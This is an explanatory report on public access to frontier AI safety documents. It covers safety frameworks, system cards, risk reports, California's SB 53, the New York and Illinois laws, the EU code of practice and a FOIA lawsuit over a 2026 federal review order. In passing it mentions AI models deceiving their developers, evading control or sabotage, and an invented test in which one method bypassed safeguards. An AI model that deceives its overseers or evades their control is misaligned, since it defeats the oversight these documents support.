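# Public rights to inspect and challenge frontier AI safety documents

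## What are frontier AI safety documents, and who holds them?

Frontier AI safety documents record what a highly capable AI model can do, what serious harm it could cause, and why its developer considers it safe enough to release. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Serious harm here means help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, or a model that works against the intentions of the people who run it. Developers write most of these documents, and outside testers, auditors and government bodies write the rest. The documents were voluntary at first, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of them.

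People outside the companies bear much of the risk that these documents assess. They may be able to read a document in full, comment on it before a release, or ask a court or regulator to examine it, depending on the type of document and, even more, on who has a copy.

### The main types

The most general type is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The developer writes it and usually publishes it in full. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and eight include conditions for halting development. A framework applies to every frontier model the company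 trains but contains no findings about any particular model, so readers can learn from it what the company promised but not whether it kept those promises.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It typically gives test results on weapons-related knowledge, hacking, responses to harmful requests and behaviour when the model acts on a computer by itself, and describes the developer's safeguards. The whole card is public, but it is a summary, and the developer normally keeps the transcripts and raw scores behind it.

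*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This goes further than a set of results because the developer must explain why its evidence is sufficient and why complying with its own framework would keep risk acceptably low. Usually, the developer writes the case before a major decision, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The public has no role in this process. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that they can create false assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

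An evaluation report describes how someone tested a model and what the tests showed. The developer, a private evaluator or a government body may write it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking exercises and on simulated networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that, in the institute's published results, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. The evaluator and usually the developer see the full results, and the public sees what they agree or choose to release.

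Some developers also write an internal risk report, which assesses danger across the company's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues its position on misalignment (the possibility that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend) through eight numbered claims, a structure that resembles a safety case. It is 186 pages long, and a new edition appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The public version is redacted, and few people see the full text. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to an internal review team, its wider technical staff and METR, and asked the review team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it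 received five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

An audit report assesses whether a company has followed its own framework or the law, whereas an evaluation report covers tests of the model. The auditor writes the audit report, and the full text normally goes to the company or to whoever commissioned the work. Such audits are still uncommon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance structure, had gained the power to demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not used it.

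Incident reports cover what went wrong, why, and what the developer did about it. The developer writes them, and its staff are often the only people who see every detail. The same article describes one incident that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It redacted a different incident in full, so outside readers cannot tell how much that incident matters. Anthropic had asked its model Claude to review the draft report. The published review includes the objection that Anthropic could have described the redacted incident in more abstract terms, a criticism Anthropic called fair.

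### One model from testing to release

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, illustrates who holds these documents. Anthropic tested the model first, so it holds the first and fullest set of records. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR.

METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which Anthropic printed in the system card. The two private organisations then had records of the tests, and the public had the summary they had both approved.

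Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". For the reasoning, it refers readers to the August Risk Report, which the public can read only with redactions. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, read the internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the arrangement gave outsiders no rights. The public got an informed second opinion because the company allowed one, and got it four weeks after the model's release.

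Governments and courts can also hold these documents. A government testing body such as the AI Security Institute keeps its own results and any papers the developer has given it. In the European Union, developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A court holds a document if someone sues and one of the parties submits it as evidence, though a judge may keep all or part of it from public view.

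### Why the holder matters

An access-to-information law lets anyone request records that public bodies hold, subject to listed exceptions. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a Freedom of Information Act, and the European Union has a regulation on access to its institutions' documents. None of these laws gives the public a general right to demand documents from a private company, so people normally can't use them to obtain a safety document held only by a developer or a private evaluator such as METR.

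Anthropic can ignore a citizen's request for a full risk report, but if it sends the report to a government institute, the citizen can request it from the institute, which is legally required to answer. A company that expects such requests may therefore prefer to show officials a document on its own systems rather than give them a copy.

A request can still fail because of an exemption, a legal ground that permits or requires a public body to withhold a record. Common grounds include national security and commercial confidentiality. Commercial confidentiality often depends on whether the information is a trade secret, meaning that it is kept secret and has commercial value because it is secret. A developer might claim that its training methods, and perhaps the details of its safeguards, are trade secrets.

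### Three rights and their model in environmental law

The rights at issue are to see safety documents, to influence the decisions that rest on them, and to challenge those decisions afterwards. The clearest statement of all three comes from environmental law, in a treaty that governments adopted at Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998 and that has been in force since October 2001. Article 1, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), requires each party to let the public obtain environmental information, take part in decisions that affect the environment, and seek a legal remedy when something goes wrong. The United Kingdom and the European Union are parties to the treaty, but the United States is not.

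The right to information lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority has one month to respond, or two if the request is large or complex. It may refuse on listed grounds, including commercial confidentiality and the interests of a third party who supplied the information without a legal duty to do so and objects to its release. The second ground would matter a good deal if lawmakers copied the model for AI, because developers give much of their material to government testers voluntarily. The convention requires authorities to interpret the grounds narrowly, consider the public interest in disclosure, and release whatever they can separate from the confidential part.

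The right to participate applies when a public authority decides whether to permit certain activities, such as large industrial projects. Early in the procedure, the authority must tell the people concerned what the applicant proposes and what decisions it could make. The people concerned include environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law.

The third right is access to justice. The preamble calls for effective judicial mechanisms that are open to the public, including organisations, and an authority that refuses a request for information must tell the applicant how to seek a review. Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court, and a person without it loses before the judge considers the merits. In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well.

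The convention's rights to information and participation depend on a public authority, which can be government at any level or a private body that carries out public functions or provides public services under government control. Access to justice is broader, because Article 9(3) also requires a way for members of the public who meet any criteria in national law to challenge private persons who breach national environmental law. Governments need only "encourage" private operators whose activities affect the environment to inform the public. The right to information covers only environmental information, which would probably include a permit file on a data centre's energy use or emissions but not test results on whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The convention can therefore serve as a template for rights to AI safety documents, but for the most part it does not grant those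 rights itself.

It also explains why environmental law offers the nearest comparison. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects that must be completed before a public authority approves the project. Like a safety case, it is a technical forecast of harm, often written or paid for by the party that wants to go ahead. Members of the public have been challenging defective EIAs in court for decades.

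### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Frontier AI companies made voluntary promises of openness before statutes required it. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to the same commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

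In paragraph VII of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out the other promises, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". The exception applies only where the harm from disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share more detailed material with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII asks them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including the public, take part in assessing the risks.

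Paragraph VII gives business secrets only a limited exemption. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, stresses that it calls for proportionality, so a company has to weigh how sensitive the information is against what society would gain from seeing it. On this basis, he proposes that a company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give its home government the exact security level and the measures behind that statement. The weakness is that the text names only the company to weigh these interests and gives members of the public no procedure for contesting the result. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promises and added that other regulatory measures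 would obviously have to accompany them.

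## What must developers publish, and what may they redact?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide how much the public should see. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the larger developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of California's wording, including a rule that lets developers redact what they publish. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers give a regulator the full document but have to publish no more than a summary.

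### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but has little revenue therefore has to publish only a short product description.

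The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
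- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person closely directs with a model's help seems to fall outside this definition, so a developer could leave that danger out of the documents the law requires, though many system cards cover it.

### What the public receives in California

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute does not set the thresholds or a standard for how strict they should be. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new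 version with a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore not learn that a company has relaxed a threshold until after the change has taken effect.

The second document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. The law does not require developers to answer people who contact them.

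Because the statute requires only summaries, a developer can comply without publishing a full safety case, the raw scores or the test transcripts. It can also shorten a summary without redacting anything, so a reader sees no mark where material was left out.

The transparency report doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own work, because the duty to publish begins when the company makes a model available for someone else to use. For these internal models, a large developer sends a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The change matters because a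 company can use a highly capable model for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

### The redaction rule

A developer may redact text where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. It may also redact text to comply with another federal or state law. The first two grounds cover the developer's own secrets and security, so an outside evaluator's wish to keep a test confidential would not be enough by itself.

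Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 lets a developer remove a passage to protect a genuine trade secret without considering how useful the passage would be to the public.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company could say, for example, that it had removed a method of bypassing its safeguards to protect public safety. If even that description would help an attacker, the company can say less. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years.

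No clause requires developers to send the unredacted document to a state official or gives anyone a procedure for contesting a redaction. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and excessive redaction would arguably make a document non-compliant. In that case, the Attorney General could probably obtain the hidden text through an investigation or the exchange of evidence before trial, and the five-year rule makes it more likely that the text still exists. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary, and the only available evidence might be the company's own description of it.

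### What only the state receives in California

SB 53 exempts the following from the California Public Records Act, the state's access-to-information law:

- reports of critical safety incidents sent to the Office of Emergency Services
- reports of catastrophic risk assessments for internal use
- reports by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents

A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. The exemption from the records act appears to cover the public's reports as well, so one citizen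 could not use the act to read another's report.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify a limit on access to public records. The Legislature justified exempting these reports by saying they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a sound reason to withhold details of a vulnerability that is still unfixed, but a weaker one for an incident the company fixed long ago. The exemption still has no time limit and does not require officials to release the harmless parts of a report.

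From January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Readers could learn from it that incidents are becoming more common, but they are unlikely to learn which company's safety document failed to anticipate them.

### A finding before and after redaction

The following example is invented. Suppose a developer's published framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles the rate at which untrained people succeed at a biological planning task. Its internal evaluation report might contain this passage:

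> Twenty novices used the model and twenty used only internet search to plan the task described in Annex B. Nine in the model group and five in the search group produced a workable plan, a ratio of 1.8. In a separate test, our safeguards refused 188 of 200 harmful requests. The other 12 all used the method described in Annex C. We have since changed the safeguards but have not repeated the test.

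The published system card might then contain this one:

> Novices who used the model did better than novices who used internet search, but the difference was below the threshold in our framework. Our safeguards refused most harmful requests. [Redacted: details of the task and of one method for evading safeguards. Reason: public safety.]

Each published statement is true. The redaction is also easy to defend, because the task description could help someone make a weapon and the evasion method could help them get past the safeguards.

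But readers of the card can't see how close the model came to the threshold. If one more person in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 2.0 and the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards. Readers can't tell that the experiment was too small to settle the question, either. With these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 0.7 to 4.4, so the model might give no help at all or might quadruple the success rate. Readers also can't learn that 6% of the harmful requests got through, or that nobody has tested the repair.

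The developer left these facts out of a summary rather than redacting them, so SB 53 does not require it to mention or explain the omission, and the five-year retention rule does not apply to them. A stricter rule on trade secrets would not make the developer publish them. The law would have to specify what a summary must contain, such as sample sizes, scores and the distance from each threshold.

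### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Both use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and, almost word for word, its redaction rule. In September 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the people who audit AI systems.

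| Law | What reaches the public | What goes to the state instead | Can officials obtain redacted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Safety framework and transparency report | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, employee reports | No clause gives it to them |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two documents, and a list of registered developers | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Not at present, but a state office may make rules on the submission of frameworks |
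| Illinois SB 315 (registration from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | The same two documents, a list of registered developers, an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, employee reports | Officials receive the redacted audit report, and only the auditor has a right to the full material |
| California SB 813 (state criteria due by 1 January 2028) | Criteria for designating auditors | Designated auditors' annual reports on their methods, with no special records exemption | No clause gives it to them |

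New York nearly gave state officials access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the earlier version of the law required large developers to make these available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It also required them to commission an independent audit every year and publish a report of it with appropriate redactions. The Governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text contains neither requirement. It also doesn't require a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, although Capitol News Illinois reported in July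 2026 that New York did.

New York could recover some of this through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including the "transmission" of frameworks to the office. Since anyone can already read the published framework, such a rule would add little unless it covered the redacted parts. The redaction clause would not obviously prevent this, because it applies to documents that a developer publishes, not to those it sends to the state. The act's list of records exempt from disclosure does not mention frameworks, so if someone requested an unredacted framework from the office, officials would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's access-to-information law to withhold it.

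That list also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports of internal-use risk assessments made under section 1421 of the act, but section 1422 is what requires developers to send summaries of those assessments to the state. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries, but the argument would probably fail because the legislature plainly meant to keep them confidential and the act separately requires the office to restrict access to them.

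Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to examine whether the developer has substantially complied with its publication and safety duties. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

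The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. Even so, this is the only provision in the state laws that lets someone outside the company compare the redacted and unredacted versions. In the invented example, the auditor could see the ratio of 1.8 and the missing retest. Because the redaction rule is in the same section of the act as the duties the auditor must check, an auditor who found a redaction unnecessary could also record it as a deviation from the law.

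But the auditor can't order the developer to restore redacted text. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes those redactions, so it could remove the auditor's criticism of its earlier redactions if it could claim one of the statutory grounds. The act also lets officials request the report, but again "with redactions", so they get no more than the public does.

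The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted audit report in officials' possession, and the auditor's working papers, from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but the law does not require anyone to give officials an unredacted report.

Under SB 813, one of California's September laws, the public may learn more about who audits AI companies and how, but the act does not entitle anyone to read what an auditor found. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set out by January 2028 how auditors can apply for designation as "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation then reports each year on its standards, its methods and any changes in funding that bear on its independence. It may redact those reports on much the same grounds as developers have under SB 53, but it may also withhold trade secrets that are not its own,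 presumably including a client's. The act expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. It became law on 9 September, the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, covered audits required by state statute and had the auditor give its report to the audited company. If the final law kept that scope, the registry has little to do with frontier safety for now, because SB 53 requires no audit.

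### Could federal law displace the state rules?

Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore keep material out of a Californian transparency report without any new federal statute.

In July 2026 Latham & Watkins still advised developers to prepare for the duties in all three states. The federal measure it described was President Trump's June executive order, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review does not by itself override a state's publication duty. Preemption would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and it remains the main legal uncertainty over these laws.

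Federal rules could also replace state ones with the states' consent. California and New York allow their officials to designate a federal standard for reporting incidents, and a developer that meets it satisfies the state's incident rules but must still publish its framework and transparency report. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal standard can count as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal standard must include equivalent incident reporting and audits and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, but the act does not expressly require it to make companies publish a framework. Illinois officials could insist on publication before designating a federal standard. If they did not, residents might lose access to a document that the state act requires developers to publish.

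### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code that month. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

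Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory prepares a Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and what conditions would undermine that reasoning. The report also contains the risk assessment results, with random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations so that the AI Office can interpret the results itself. The office receives all of this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. In the invented example, the office could see that the model had come within one participant of the threshold.

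The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the framework and the Model Report only if, and only so far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. The Model Report summary must still include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories need not publish this summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full assessment.

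The signatory first judges whether publication is necessary, but the AI Office can disagree. The Office has the full report, so it can compare a published summary with the original, which no Californian official can do. Californian readers, however, are entitled to a transparency report for every new frontier model a company releases, whether or not the company thinks publication would reduce any risk.

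A company that releases the same model in California and the EU will often publish one system card for everyone, so European readers benefit from California's rule. The most detailed document stays with regulators in Brussels.

### What companies have redacted so far

Outsiders cannot easily measure how much companies withhold, because a short summary, unlike a marked redaction, doesn't show that anything was left out. The best evidence so far is the METR researchers' finding that the redactions in Anthropic's August Risk Report made no difference to their review of its misalignment section.

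This is some evidence that a company can redact without misleading its readers. But it comes from a single developer that chose to let outsiders compare the redacted and unredacted versions, so it is weak evidence about companies that have never allowed that comparison.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers these redactions. The duty to describe and justify redactions applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card leaves its reasoning on misalignment to the August Risk Report. If the card's summary is enough to comply, Anthropic could argue that it published the Risk Report voluntarily and need not explain its redactions to the public. If the card depends on the Risk Report for the required summary, the redaction rule should also apply to the relevant parts of the report.

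## Can records requests reach what the US and UK governments hold?

State laws leave most full safety documents with the companies, and much of what officials do receive is exempt from state records requests. The US and British governments are another possible source, because their officials create records when they test frontier models, write to developers about them and draft the rules for reviewing them. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and its British namesake cover those records, subject to exemptions. In a US lawsuit over the federal rules for reviewing new models, the government identified 30 records in October 2026 and released none of them.

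### How a US request works

To make a FOIA request, a person sends a letter, email or web form to the agency that probably holds the records. The requester doesn't have to be a US citizen or give a reason, but must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. FOIA applies to federal agencies, including some offices close to the president, but not to Congress, the courts or the president's immediate advisers. It covers only records that the agency created or obtained and that it controls. If officials read a safety case on a developer's own system, their notes would probably be covered, even if the safety case itself was not.

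The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and ten more in unusual circumstances. The documents often come much later. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists' rights, reports that US Central Command takes an average of 1,011 days to process a request and the State Department roughly 564.

A requester with a "compelling need" can ask for expedited processing. A need qualifies if delay could threaten someone's life or safety, or if a person whose main work is informing the public urgently needs to report on government activity. The agency must decide whether to expedite within ten calendar days. If it agrees, it must process the request as soon as practicable, but the act sets no deadline. The Justice Department agreed to expedite the foundation's request for a legal memo on a luxury jet from Qatar, then estimated that release would take 620 days.

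If an agency refuses, the requester can appeal to a more senior official in the same agency and then sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. In court, the agency normally has to produce a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index lists each withheld record, describes it without revealing its contents, and gives the exemption the agency relies on, so that the requester can contest the refusal without having seen the records.

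The judge then considers the refusal afresh, without assuming that the agency was right. Courts read the exemptions narrowly, and the agency must justify what it withholds, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case about a request to the Justice Department. A judge can read the records in private and order the agency to release any part that can reasonably be separated from the exempt material. In national security cases, however, judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements, so their review is often less searching than the formal standard suggests.

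### The exemptions most likely to cover AI records

FOIA has nine exemptions, and the government relied on four of them in the AI lawsuit. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires the agency to withhold. The Department of Justice lists statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose and marks those on which courts have disagreed.

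Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that a legal privilege would protect in ordinary litigation. Separate privileges protect lawyers' advice, communications with the president and close advisers, and officials' deliberations before a decision. When the Office of the Secretary of Defense (2025) denied in full a request for Pentagon records, it described deliberative records as internal documents that form part of the decision-making process and contain subjective evaluations. The deliberative privilege exists so that officials can give candid advice, and it generally doesn't cover the policy they finally adopt.

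Exemption 4 is the main obstacle to getting a developer's own safety documents. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court decided what "confidential" means in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Under a test that lower courts had applied since 1974, the government had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found that it would not and ordered the release, but a retailers' association appealed and won.

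The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices dissented in part and would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

A frontier developer's full risk report is very likely to meet this test if the developer keeps it secret and gives a copy to a federal testing centre under a confidentiality agreement, no matter how useful the report would be to the public. Passages the developer has already published would not meet it, because they are no longer private.

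Congress had added another condition in 2016, too late to apply to the newspaper's request. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that under Exemption 4 this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. This restores some of what requesters lost in 2019. A developer could plausibly show that releasing a training method would cause such harm, but would find that harder to show for a two-year-old test score on a model it has withdrawn.

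Before an agency releases information that may be commercially confidential, it normally tells the developer and considers any objections. The developer can also sue to prevent the release. A requester may therefore have to persuade the agency and then wait while the developer argues against disclosure.

### The executive order of June 2026

The lawsuit concerns the rules that officials use to review models, not any developer's safety document. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the order's two main instructions on frontier models. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and to agree a voluntary framework with developers.

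Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Selected organisations called "trusted partners" can then use the model before its general release. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days.

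The order does not require companies to take part. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in its section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But Mondaq warns that participation may become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

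Events that June gave developers reason to take the warning seriously. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners, whose names they did not publish, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Also that month, OpenAI agreed to limit distribution of its new models to government-vetted partners.

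The order also created a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, but did not identify the participating companies or their terms.

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the review framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official reportedly said the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day several technology companies went to Washington to review the text, which Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described as the current draft. Whether the document was final or a draft matters a good deal under Exemption 5.

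The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the outlet that there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy group, had already filed his own FOIA request for the framework.

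### From request to lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on 7 August: BIS, the Treasury, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the Executive Office of the President. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for six things:

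- the complete text of the review framework
- records identifying the companies that had joined it, had received an invitation or were under consideration
- records identifying its legal authority
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE
- records identifying GOLD EAGLE's actual and prospective members
- records identifying GOLD EAGLE's legal authority

The group requested expedited processing and, if an agency withheld anything, a Vaughn index. It did not ask for the classified benchmark, a developer's safety case or the results of any model test.

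El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, gives a sworn account of the replies. On 17 August ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". She treated this as a refusal to expedite the request and appealed the next day. The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that it could not accept requests as attachments, so on 25 August she resent the text in the body of an email. By 1 September BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests.

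ONCD's own figures partly support its explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, when it received 13 new requests and processed 110. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) lists one full-time contract attorney among its FOIA staff. At that quarter's pace, though, the office could have cleared the whole backlog in about four months.

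Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. The ordinary deadline of 20 working days had not yet passed, so its strongest complaint was that ONCD, BIS and the Treasury had failed to grant expedited processing within ten days. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would take effect before the court decided the whole case. The injunction would have required the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and, by 30 September, to release the records or justify withholding them.

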